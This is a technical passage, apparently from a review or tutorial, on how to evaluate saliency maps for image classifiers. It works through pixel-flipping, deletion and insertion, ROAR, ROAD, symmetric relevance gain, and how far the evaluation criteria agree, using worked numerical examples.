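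For the single neuron $f = \max(0,\;3x_1+x_2-2x_3)$ at $(1, 4, 1)$, gradient × input gives input 3 a negative score and deep Taylor LRP does not, but both rank the inputs in the order 2, 1, 3. Removing the inputs in that order gives outputs of 5, 1, 0, 0, so both methods have the same area, 0.23. Sensitivity analysis ranks the inputs in the order 1, 3, 2, which gives outputs of 5, 2, 4, 0 and an area of 0.57. The output rises from 2 to 4 because removing input 3 takes away evidence against the category.

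The method also needs a rule for ordering pixels with equal relevance. If a map gives zero relevance to half of the picture, the software has to remove those pixels in some order, perhaps row by row from the top, and that part of the curve then depends on the order the software uses.

### When one feature can stand in for another

The criterion assumes that each feature has a definite effect on the output. For $f = \min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, removing either feature first leaves the output at 1 because the other is enough to keep it there. The output goes 1, 1, 0 in both orders, so every map gets an area of 0.75, including one that puts all its relevance on a single feature. Sensitivity analysis also gets 0.75, although it gives both features zero because the sum is well above the cap and small changes have no effect.

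When a classifier's recorded output is a probability, covering an important region often hardly changes it. For example, if a dog's head alone is enough for a probability of 99.9%, and so is its body, covering the head hardly moves the selectivity curve, even if the saliency map ranks the head correctly.

A third feature with a weak effect of its own makes the problem worse. If $f = \min(1,\;x_1+x_2)+0.4x_3$ and all inputs are 1, the output is 1.4.

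| Order of removal | Outputs | Normalised area |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.60 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1.4, 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.64 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1.4, 1.4, 1.0, 0 | 0.74 |

Feature 3 is the only feature whose removal from the intact input lowers the output, so occlusion ranks it first. A search that always removes the feature causing the largest immediate drop would also start with feature 3. It would miss the best order, which begins with a removal that doesn't change the output.

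Møller and colleagues identify a condition that rules this out. The set of $n$ features that best preserves the output must always be contained in the best set of $n+1$. Under this condition, the ranking with the best area picks out the best set of every size. The corresponding condition for removal fails in the example, where the best single feature to remove is 3 but the best pair is 1 and 2. No ranking can match both, so "the features with the strongest effect" has no single meaning here.

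### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues popularised two closely related measures, deletion and insertion, in the paper that introduced random masking. Deletion is the same as pixel-flipping: it removes the highest-ranked pixels first and records the probability of the category. Insertion starts from an image whose content has been removed and restores pixels from most to least relevant, and a larger area under the probability curve indicates a better map. Petsiuk and colleagues set removed pixels to zero in the deletion test and started the insertion test from a blurred copy of the image.

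An insertion curve read backwards shows what happens when the least relevant features are removed first, so it tests the bottom of the ranking as well as the top. For the four-feature sum, insertion gives 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10, with an area of 0.625, which is 1 minus the deletion area. With the usual deletion order, this relation holds for sums but not in general. For $\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$, deletion gives 1, 1, 0 and insertion gives 0, 1, 1, so both areas are 0.75. The two measures can therefore give conflicting results for the same maps, as they did in the brain tumour study. Møller and colleagues derive the relation for any model, provided that both tests use the same removal rule, but their deletion formula removes the highest-ranked features last instead of first.

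Papers also use the same names for different removal rules. *FRInGe* (2026) follows Petsiuk's protocol but uses a blurred image for both measures, averaging over a window that would be 23 pixels wide for a 224 × 224 image. *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses grey for both. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes insertion as adding pixels to a blank image. Deletion scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the rules match. Some papers also sort the pixels differently. *FRInGe* ranks each pixel by its largest absolute score across the colour channels, so it removes strong evidence against a category early, which can raise the curve.

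### A different measure with the same name

Nigri and colleagues took the term "selectivity" from the tutorial but used it for a different measure in their study of Alzheimer's scans. They computed an ordinary occlusion map, which hides one small cube at a time, and a second map that hides everything except that cube. They did the equivalent for their own Swap Test, which exchanges cubes between scans. For each method, selectivity is the Pearson correlation between the two maps. They expected it to be negative, because an important region should cause a large drop when it is missing and a small one when it is all that remains.

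For the four-feature sum, the output drops by 4, 3, 2 and 1 when each feature is removed alone, and by 6, 7, 8 and 9 when all the others are removed instead. The correlation between the two sets of drops is exactly −1, as it is for any sum whose features contribute different amounts. The measure tests whether a region has the same effect alone as it does alongside the others, which is partly a property of the model. It uses no ranking or curve, and it cannot score a gradient map because a gradient has no reversed version to compare it with.

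Across four networks, the correlation ranged from −0.36 to −0.64 for the Swap Test and from −0.06 to 0.22 for occlusion. However, the design of the comparison favours the Swap Test. Each cube was 20 voxels wide in a scan of 100 × 100 × 100, so the reversed form of occlusion blanked out 99.2% of the scan. The reversed form of the Swap Test replaced only one cube of the patient's scan, using real tissue from someone else. The poor result for occlusion may therefore reflect how the networks respond to almost empty scans more than the quality of the occlusion maps.

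### Damage or lost evidence

The same problem affects pixel-flipping. A network learns from intact photographs and then has to classify photographs full of black squares. If its output falls, the removed squares may have held the evidence, or the network may have failed because the image was unlike anything in its training data. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* raises this objection to all methods that alter the input, and Montavon and colleagues raised it against their own test. They warn that the result depends to some extent on how features are removed, and advise keeping the altered image as close as possible to real data so that the network still works reliably.

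The damage matters more because it varies between maps, depending on the pattern of the removed pixels. Suppose a tester removes 10% of the pixels from a 224 × 224 image. If the removed pixels form one square block, about 89% of the 3 × 3 windows that a typical first layer examines remain untouched. If they are scattered at random, only about 39% ($0.9^9$) of the windows do. Removing pixels in the order given by a noisy map can therefore lower the output quickly by breaking up textures across the image, even if the map identifies no evidence.

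*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tested for this by including random noise in a comparison of saliency methods, and concluded that isolated pixels and lost information both contribute to the fall. The most direct evidence comes from *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024), which found that a random removal order consistently beat established saliency methods under the removal rules that confused the network most.

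Even very small damage to an image can mislead. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) filled removed pixels by simple inpainting, which estimates them from their surroundings. The curve for integrated gradients had by far the fastest initial fall, but then levelled off. The review attributes the early fall to adversarial examples, images in which a tiny change misleads the network, and notes that occlusion and LRP did not produce them. The area under the curve alone would not reveal this pattern. Outputs of 10, 4, 4, 4, 0 and 10, 7, 4, 1, 0 have the same normalised area of 0.425, although the first curve falls sharply and then stalls. The curves are therefore worth publishing along with the areas.

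In medical images, removing a region can even create evidence of disease, since a blanked-out part of a brain scan resembles the tissue loss of Alzheimer's disease. If a map correctly marks a shrunken region in a patient's scan, removing that region might raise the network's score for the disease, so a good map would appear to be the opposite of selective.

### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network has seen such images in training, a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than the images being unfamiliar.

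The first drawback is computing time. Testing ten saliency methods at five levels of removal requires training 50 new networks, whereas pixel-flipping needs only the original one.

The second problem is that the retrained network may use different evidence from the network that the map explains. Suppose two features always carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. A correct map ranks the first feature highest, but a network retrained without it can learn to use the second and lose no accuracy. The correct map would then score no better on ROAR than a random one. ROAR measures whether the information is still available anywhere in the picture, which is a property of the dataset.

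Retraining also lets the network learn from the shape of the removed region. If a map outlines a duck and the tester blanks out the highest-ranked pixels, the hole is duck-shaped. The retrained network can recognise that shape, so accuracy stays high because the map was good. Rong and colleagues pointed out this leakage in 2022.

Damaged images can instead be included in ordinary training. Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of the ResNet50 network, one of which was trained with more elaborate image alterations. That version still recognised heavily covered pictures with confidence, apparently because it had learned to ignore patches of constant colour. Such a network is easier to test, but a tester who wants to explain a network already in use cannot replace it with a different one.

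### Filling the gaps realistically

ROAD (remove and debias), which Rong and colleagues introduced in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It sets each one to a weighted average of its neighbours, solving for all of them together, then adds a little noise so that the filled areas don't look unnaturally smooth. In one dimension, two removed pixels between neighbours of 10 and 40 become 20 and 30 before the noise is added, since each must equal the average of the values on either side. ROAD keeps the original network without retraining it, so it takes much less computation than ROAR. *What Pixels Are Enough?* reports ROAD alongside deletion and insertion.

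More elaborate rules use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to fill in the missing part. Blücher and colleagues found that this disrupted the networks least of the five fillings they tried. On a vision transformer, the effect was close to that of leaving the patches out altogether, which is possible with transformers. But generating an image for every step of every curve takes a lot of computation.

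Realistic filling can fail to remove the evidence. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) consider a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow highest, so the tester removes it first. The generator then fills the gap with new snow to match the rest of the picture, so the output stays high and the correct map gets a poor score. If the tester removes the dog instead, the generator may fill that gap with snow too, which adds evidence. ROAD has a milder form of this problem, because a removed patch of blue sky is filled with blue sky again. Realistic filling is least reliable when a classifier depends on the background, which is a fault that many users want a saliency map to reveal.

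### What counts as absent

Even without any damage, the choice of filling affects which ranking is best. A linear function treats all inputs alike, so no image can confuse it. If $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$, replacing the value $x_i$ by $b_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i\,(x_i-b_i)$$

Take $f = 4x_1+3x_2+2x_3+x_4$ again, but with the first pixel at 0.6 and the others at 1. The output is 8.4.

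| Removed pixel becomes | Drop, pixel 1 | Drop, pixel 2 | Drop, pixel 3 | Drop, pixel 4 | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2, 3, 4, 1 |
| White (1) | −1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | pixel 1 last |

Pixel 1 ranks second in importance if removed pixels are set to black, and last if they are set to grey. If they are set to white, removing pixel 1 raises the output. Each of the three rankings is correct for its own replacement colour. Gradient × input multiplies $w_i$ by $x_i$, which matches the black row, so testing with black favours this method.

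Picard and colleagues prove this last point for linear models in general. When removed pixels are set to zero, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and random masking all give the best possible order. They also claim that ranking by the plain gradient minimises the deletion score when the removal rule adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel. This claim has the wrong sign, because the noise averages +0.5 and so raises the output for every positive weight. Removing the pixels with the largest weights first therefore gives the largest area instead of the smallest. Their claim would hold if the noise darkened the pixels. The table still supports the general conclusion that the removal rule determines which saliency method is best, even for the simplest models.

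### How far the ranking of methods changes

Picard and colleagues measured the effect on real networks by computing deletion scores for more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50, repeating the test with eleven removal rules. These included constant values, added noise, shuffled or locally averaged pixels, and rules that keep only some of the image's spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the rule. They found the same with a vision transformer. Kuturin and colleagues' superpixel methods showed the same dependence on a smaller scale.

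Insertion gave much steadier rankings on the ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues do not take this as a reason to trust it. They measured the distance, in the network's last layers, between each altered image and the most similar training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while 80% of the deletion score came from images close to it. Insertion starts from an image with everything removed, so maps score well if they quickly restore something the network can process at all. Methods may do this well for reasons that have little to do with the evidence for the category, in which case their ranking is stable but uninformative.

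None of the usual rules for filling in removed pixels solved the problem. Those that removed the most information also produced the strangest images. Many fillings weren't neutral, since the network confidently assigned categories to images made only of the filling. Picard and colleagues therefore built a filling for each network by searching for an image that leaves the units before the final layer at zero. It removed more information than the usual fillings for the same degree of strangeness. This advantage does not show that the resulting ranking of saliency methods is correct.

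Blücher and colleagues looked for a score that would depend less on the rule. They combined five fillings, four numbers of patches and two versions of ResNet50 into 40 set-ups, and ranked six saliency methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs. Removing the most relevant patches first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first gave 23. For three of the methods, a selection of the results looks like this:

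| Rank | Filling from other photographs, most relevant first | Filling from other photographs, least relevant first | Diffusion, most relevant first | Diffusion, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Gradients | Gradients | LRP |
| 3 | Gradients | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Gradients |

Integrated gradients came either first or last in each column, so reporting only one column could have made it look like the best or the worst method.

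Part of the explanation is that the two tests leave different amounts of room for improvement over a random order. If outputs lie between 0 and 1 and a random order has an area of $r$, the best map can lower the area by at most $r$ when the most relevant patches are replaced first, and raise it by at most $1-r$ when the least relevant are replaced first. With a filling that makes the network fail almost at once, $r$ might be 0.1. Good and bad maps then have similar scores in the first test but can differ much more in the second. With diffusion, $r$ is high and the reverse is true. The type of filling changed $r$ far more than the network or the number or shape of the patches did.

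Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract one area from the other:

$$\mathrm{SRG}=\text{Area (least relevant first)}-\text{Area (most relevant first)}$$

They call this difference the symmetric relevance gain (SRG). A random order scores 0 on average, whichever filling method is used. For the four-feature sum, the correct order scores 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25. The 40 set-ups produced only 7 different SRG rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. Shapley values average a patch's effect over many combinations of the other patches. With simple inpainting and 25 patches, they scored 0.47, compared with 0.35 for LRP, 0.25 for gradients, 0.23 for integrated gradients and 0.05 for gradient × input.

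Shapley values might lead because they are also computed by removing patches. Blücher and colleagues checked this by computing them with fillings that did not match the test's. The worst of these still scored 0.40, so matching helps but doesn't explain the lead over LRP.

Picard and colleagues ran a wider test, with 10 removal rules and 12 methods, and found SRG as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suggest that it looked stable in Blücher's test because the fillings did not remove enough information to expose the problem. The number of methods may also matter. Seven methods can be ranked in 5,040 ways and twelve in 479 million, so small differences between similar methods will produce more distinct rankings in the larger test. A large area between the two curves is still better evidence than either curve alone, because a map must get both ends of its ranking right to achieve it.

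### Methods trained on the test

Researchers now also use selectivity to design saliency methods. The tutorial recommended choosing between LRP rules by pixel-flipping when the standard ones work poorly. Two methods from 2026 go further and train a network to produce rankings that do well on the test. Ordinary training cannot handle sorting pixels, because a tiny change in a score either leaves the order unchanged or changes it abruptly. *Learn to Rank* replaces the sorting with a smooth approximation. Møller and colleagues draw a random number $k$, use added noise to select about the top $k$ pixels, fill in the rest and reward the ranking if the classifier's output stays close to the original.

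Møller and colleagues argue that if these curves define faithfulness, optimising them directly is the principled approach. Their paper's title includes the same condition. A low deletion score for a method trained this way mostly shows that the training worked, so its results on other tests are more useful evidence. They report that their method also does well on a measure of stability and passes the parameter randomisation test.

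A trained method's rankings also depend on the removal rule used in training. In the example with the first pixel at 0.6, training with black fill would teach the method to rank that pixel second, and training with grey would teach it to rank it last. Each version would score higher than the other when tested with the fill used in its training.

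## How far the three criteria agree

A saliency method that does well on one criterion may do badly on the others. A made-up image shows this most clearly, because we can decide exactly what the classifier uses.

### Four maps of one picture

The picture has 4 × 4 pixels, all with value 1. A boat fills the middle two pixels of the top two rows, with sky on either side and water below. The classifier's score for "boat" depends on two pixels of the boat, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two of the water, $x_3$ and $x_4$:

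$$f(x)=3x_1+3x_2+2x_3+2x_4$$

The score is 10, and 60% of it comes from the boat. Pixels $x_1$ and $x_3$ lie in the central 2 × 2 block.

The constant map gives every pixel the same relevance. The centre blob spreads its relevance evenly over the four central pixels. The segmentation spreads it evenly over the four boat pixels, which a separate program outlined without using the classifier. The faithful map is gradient × input, which gives relevances of 3, 3, 2 and 2 to the pixels the classifier uses.

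| Map | Mass inside (higher is better) | Continuity ratio (lower is better) | Pixel-flipping area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Centre blob | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Segmentation | 1.00 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Faithful | 0.60 | 5.1 | 0.11 |

The areas under the selectivity curves are calculated with removed pixels set to black and equally relevant pixels removed in random order. The constant map scores at chance on localisation and selectivity, but its continuity is perfect because it never changes. The centre blob never changes either, and it beats chance on the other two measures because half of its area is on the boat and half of the evidence lies under it.

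The segmentation has a perfect localisation score. Its continuity ratio is 0 as long as slight noise does not move the outline; otherwise the map would change abruptly. The faithful map loses localisation points because it shows that the classifier uses the water. Its continuity ratio of 5.1 ($\sqrt{26}$) is the worst of the four, but it equals the ratio of the classifier's output, so no map whose values add up to that output could have a lower one.

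Selectivity is the only criterion that ranks the faithful map first, and even there the segmentation beats a random order. For a classifier that adds up its evidence, suppose a map marks a share $a$ of the picture evenly and this region holds a share $e$ of the evidence. The expected area is then

$$\text{Area}=\frac{1+a-e}{2}$$

This is below 0.5 whenever $e > a$, that is, whenever the evidence is denser in the marked region than elsewhere. A map that encodes only the object's location can therefore pass all three criteria if we compare its selectivity only with a random order. It fails if the classifier relies only on something outside the marked region, such as a copyright tag, because $e$ would then be 0 and the segmentation's area would be 0.625.

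One check is to change the classifier or the category and see whether the map changes. The constant map, the blob and the segmentation fail because they stay the same. But random noise generated anew each time would pass, as it passes the randomisation tests.

### Stand-in maps on real networks

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, ran a similar comparison on real networks. They scored nine saliency methods and three stand-ins (random noise, an edge map and a centred blob) with 14 measures. They used 2,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 small CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-50.

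As expected, the blob came first on max-sensitivity. The edge map was among the best on the local Lipschitz estimate, although edges react to small changes in the image. On ResNet-50, random noise ranked well on pixel-flipping and its patch-based version, which the Quantus toolkit calls Selectivity, perhaps because scattered black pixels damage the image. No faithfulness measure placed the blob, the edge map and random noise all near the bottom for every network and dataset.

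Stassin and colleagues then compared the measures using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of methods that two measures put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Max-sensitivity and its average-case version nearly always agreed ($\tau$ between 0.88 and 1.0). No measure of faithfulness correlated significantly with any measure of robustness. This is weak evidence that faithfulness and robustness are independent, because with only 12 maps and a correction for 91 pairs of measures, a $\tau$ below about 0.75 would not normally count as significant. The study included no localisation measure.

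A fourth kind of measure rewards tidy-looking maps, and it does not exclude the blob either. In *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026) keep the most relevant 20% of pixels and join them into a tree with the shortest total length. A map scores highly if this tree is short and the pixels occupy a small area. On 250 images from PASCAL VOC, the score correlated with sparseness (up to 0.85), but not consistently with rank accuracy or with ROAD, the removal test that fills gaps from neighbouring pixels. Mesgari and colleagues say their score measures how legible a map is, which is separate from whether it is correct.

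They also acknowledge that their score favours blobs. In their main comparison, Grad-CAM on ResNet34 had the highest score, 265, while integrated gradients had 116. By their formula, a plain disc covering 20% of the picture, drawn without using the network or the image, would score about 316, higher than every method in that comparison.

### Correlations across images and across methods

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) covers the most datasets of these comparisons. They tested 14 methods on eight datasets, from MNIST digits to ImageNet photographs, with 256 correctly classified images from each. Their measures included deletion, insertion, max-sensitivity and a localisation test called impact coverage. In this test, they paste in a small patch designed to change the network's answer and check how well the highest-ranked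 pixels overlap with it. Because of the patch, the relevant region is largely known, even in a photograph.

Most rank correlations between measures were low, and Gevaert and colleagues conclude that the measures may capture different properties of a map. On the larger images, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did better on some measures, including impact coverage, while DeepLIFT and two related methods did better on others. The suggested reason is that Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP produce coarse maps, while the other three produce fine-grained ones.

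A low correlation can also come from noise in either measure, even when both measure the same property. Sensitivity-n, for example, removes random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in output with the total relevance of the removed pixels. On large images, repeated runs with different random sets gave noticeably different results until Gevaert and colleagues removed whole segments instead of single pixels.

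Different removal rules, by contrast, gave similar results. On ImageNet, the deletion scores for a constant fill correlated at 0.87 with those for blur and at 0.85 with those for random values. Gevaert and colleagues calculated each correlation across images for one method at a time and then averaged over the methods. Some images lose their classification easily whichever fill is used, and this alone produces a high correlation. The following deletion scores (lower is better) show how the correlations can be high even when the removal rule changes which method comes first, as Picard and colleagues found.

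| Method | Black, image 1 | Black, image 2 | Blur, image 1 | Blur, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First method | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Second method | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

For each method, both fillings rank the images in the same order, so the correlation across images is perfect. But the second method does better with black, and the first does better with blur. A study comparing methods therefore needs the correlation across methods.

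Stassin and colleagues ranked saliency methods by pixel flipping with different fillings, and the $\tau$ between two rankings was sometimes below 0.2. Removing patches of 14 × 14 pixels gave much more consistent rankings, with every $\tau$ above 0.85. They tested only black, white and two kinds of random value as fillings, so the result does not extend to realistic fillings.

Even measures of the same type can disagree. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, reports strong correlations among five faithfulness measures, including AOPC, but none between these and two others. Those two also could not separate the saliency methods statistically, which again suggests noise.

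### Stability against sensitivity to the category

Maeß, Montavon and colleagues looked for the properties behind several measures at once. In *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, they compute one image's maps for all categories, divide each map by its sum, and place them side by side as the columns of a matrix. The matrix has singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, which measure how strongly it amplifies different combinations of outputs. From these they define

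$$\text{Stability}=\frac{1}{\sigma_1},\qquad \text{Sensitivity}=\sqrt{\sum_k\sigma_k^2},\qquad \mathrm{SSM}=\text{Stability}\times\text{Sensitivity}$$

Three cases with two pixels and two categories show what the combined score, SSM, rewards.

| Map for category 1 | Map for category 2 | Stability | Sensitivity | SSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
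| (3, −2) | (−2, 3) | 0.2 | 5.10 | 1.02 |

Uniform maps are stable but identical for both categories. The maps in the last row differ between categories, but large positive and negative values cancel out within each map, as happens in noisy gradient maps. The maps in the middle row are stable and differ between categories. Stability here differs from explanation continuity because it is judged from one image, without comparison with a slightly altered copy.

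The experiment used 100 images each from ImageNet and MNIST. Maeß and colleagues varied LRP's $\gamma$, the extra weight on positive contributions, and SmoothGrad's noise level, and recorded which value of each setting scored best on each measure. The other measures were pixel-flipping over the first 5% of features, and entropy, which is low when a map concentrates its relevance on few pixels.

| Measure | LRP $\gamma$, ImageNet | LRP $\gamma$, MNIST | SmoothGrad noise, ImageNet | SmoothGrad noise, MNIST |
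|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSM | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Pixel-flipping | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Entropy | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Maeß and colleagues conclude that pixel-flipping and entropy partly capture the trade-off between stability and sensitivity, but that the best settings differ between measures. This difference matters most for LRP on ImageNet. There, $\gamma = 0.3$ scored best on both pixel-flipping and entropy, and the paper uses this value to illustrate maps that are stable but may not distinguish between categories. Pixel-flipping tracks the output for only one category, so it cannot directly penalise a map that looks the same for every other category.

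The SSM also has a weakness, because a low score can have more than one cause. SmoothGrad scored 1.00 on MNIST, the lowest possible value. This suggests that its maps for the ten digits were nearly identical, but one map whose positive and negative values almost cancel would produce the same score. Dividing that map by its sum, which is close to zero, makes its column much larger than the others, as with (100, −99) next to (0.5, 0.5), so one singular value outweighs the rest.

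### Opposite results for two classes

Localisation with a known answer can also conflict with selectivity within a single dataset. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, generated noisy series of 150 time steps and added a level shift, pulse, sine wave or trend at a random position. In each of the eight datasets, the two classes differed only in the height or only in the length of this feature, and class 1 had the higher or longer one. They trained ResNet and InceptionTime on each dataset and explained their predictions with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

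The known-answer score was the area under the precision–recall curve, adjusted so that chance performance scores 0. The removal score was the difference between the results of removing the least relevant steps first and removing the most relevant steps first, as in SRG. Averaged over networks and methods, the known-answer score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the removal score was higher for class 0 in six. Within single classes, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

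Baer and colleagues conclude that the scores measure different aspects of a map. They add that a network may use only part of the feature, such as the point where a level shift begins, and a map that shows this would lose known-answer points. Their detailed results suggest that the network matters too. These are the averages for sine waves of different heights:

| Network | Known answer, class 0 | Known answer, class 1 | Removal, class 0 | Removal, class 1 |
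|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| InceptionTime | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The known-answer and removal scores are higher for different classes on ResNet, but not on InceptionTime. A similar difference between the networks appears across the six datasets with pulses, sine waves or trends. The known-answer score is higher for class 1 on all six with both networks. The removal score is higher for class 0 on all six with ResNet, but on only two with InceptionTime.

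One possible cause is that the network defaults to one class when its input is damaged. If ResNet tends to predict class 1 for a damaged series, the output for class 1 hardly falls, whichever steps the tester removes first, and even a perfect map would have a removal score near zero for that class. Recording the output for a fully replaced series would show whether this happened.

### Consistency from image to image

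A measure that ranks methods differently on every image is a poor guide to the next image. Tomsett and colleagues brought this concern to saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), borrowing from psychological testing. They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the methods, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's $\alpha$, as Fresz and colleagues later did for mosaics:

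$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. They found significant inconsistencies.

Gevaert and colleagues confirmed that $\alpha$ was low for most measures, and for insertion it was low on almost every dataset. The simplest datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST, had the highest $\alpha$. Impact coverage had the highest $\alpha$ of any measure, though they could compute it only for the three datasets with large images.

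An average result can be meaningful even when $\alpha$ is low. If one of two methods wins on a share $p$ of many images, $\alpha$ is $(2p-1)^2$. A 60% share gives an $\alpha$ of just 0.04, yet over 1,000 images such a lead is far too large to be chance. The average would be reliable, but a weak basis for choosing a map for one particular image.

A high $\alpha$ does not show that a measure is valid. Fresz and colleagues call reliability necessary but not sufficient for validity. For example, max-sensitivity would rank a saliency map that always shows the same blob first on every image. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes raising $\alpha$ by changing how the classifier is trained, but this helps only people who can retrain the network they want to explain.

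### What to report

There is no standard protocol for evaluating explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) sorts measures from 362 publications into 41 groups. Sarpong and Commey advise using several different measures and reporting where they disagree.

| Criterion | Scores to give | Maps to compare with | Settings to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Mass inside an exact mask; a grid test | Uniform map, centre blob, edge map | Treatment of signs and colour channels; category explained |
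| Continuity | Median and maximum change in the map; change in the output | Constant map, centre blob | Radius, number of samples, scaling of the maps |
| Selectivity | Curves for both removal orders and their difference | Random order, centre blob, segmentation | Patch size and at least two removal rules |

The segmentation belongs in the selectivity row because a saliency map can beat it only with information about the classifier beyond the object's location. Gevaert and colleagues found that scores from the two removal orders were strongly correlated across images, so they suggest using only one order to save computing time. But in Blücher and colleagues' tests, integrated gradients came first with one order and last with the other, which is a reason to use both.

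Papers should also report more than averages over images. Gevaert and colleagues recommend giving the share of images on which one method beats another. DeepSHAP, a slower relative of DeepLIFT, beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images by most measures, but lost on most MNIST images. Results for each class would show reversals like the one in the time-series study. Settings should be chosen on images that are not used for testing. *Hidden Monotonicity* does this, tuning its methods on a validation set and reporting localisation, pixel-flipping and max-sensitivity separately on a test set.

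Combining the criteria into one score would hide much of this. Suppose we rescale each column of the four-map table so that the best map gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and then average each map's scores. The segmentation gets 0.82, the centre blob 0.55, the faithful map 0.49 and the constant map 0.33. A reader who saw only these averages would choose the segmentation, which ignores the classifier.

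The average also depends on which other maps are in the comparison. If we add a very unstable map with a continuity ratio of 143 and middling scores on the other two criteria, the faithful map's rescaled continuity rises from 0 to 0.96 and its average from 0.49 to 0.81. The faithful map, its three original scores (0.60, 5.1 and 0.11) and the classifier are all unchanged.
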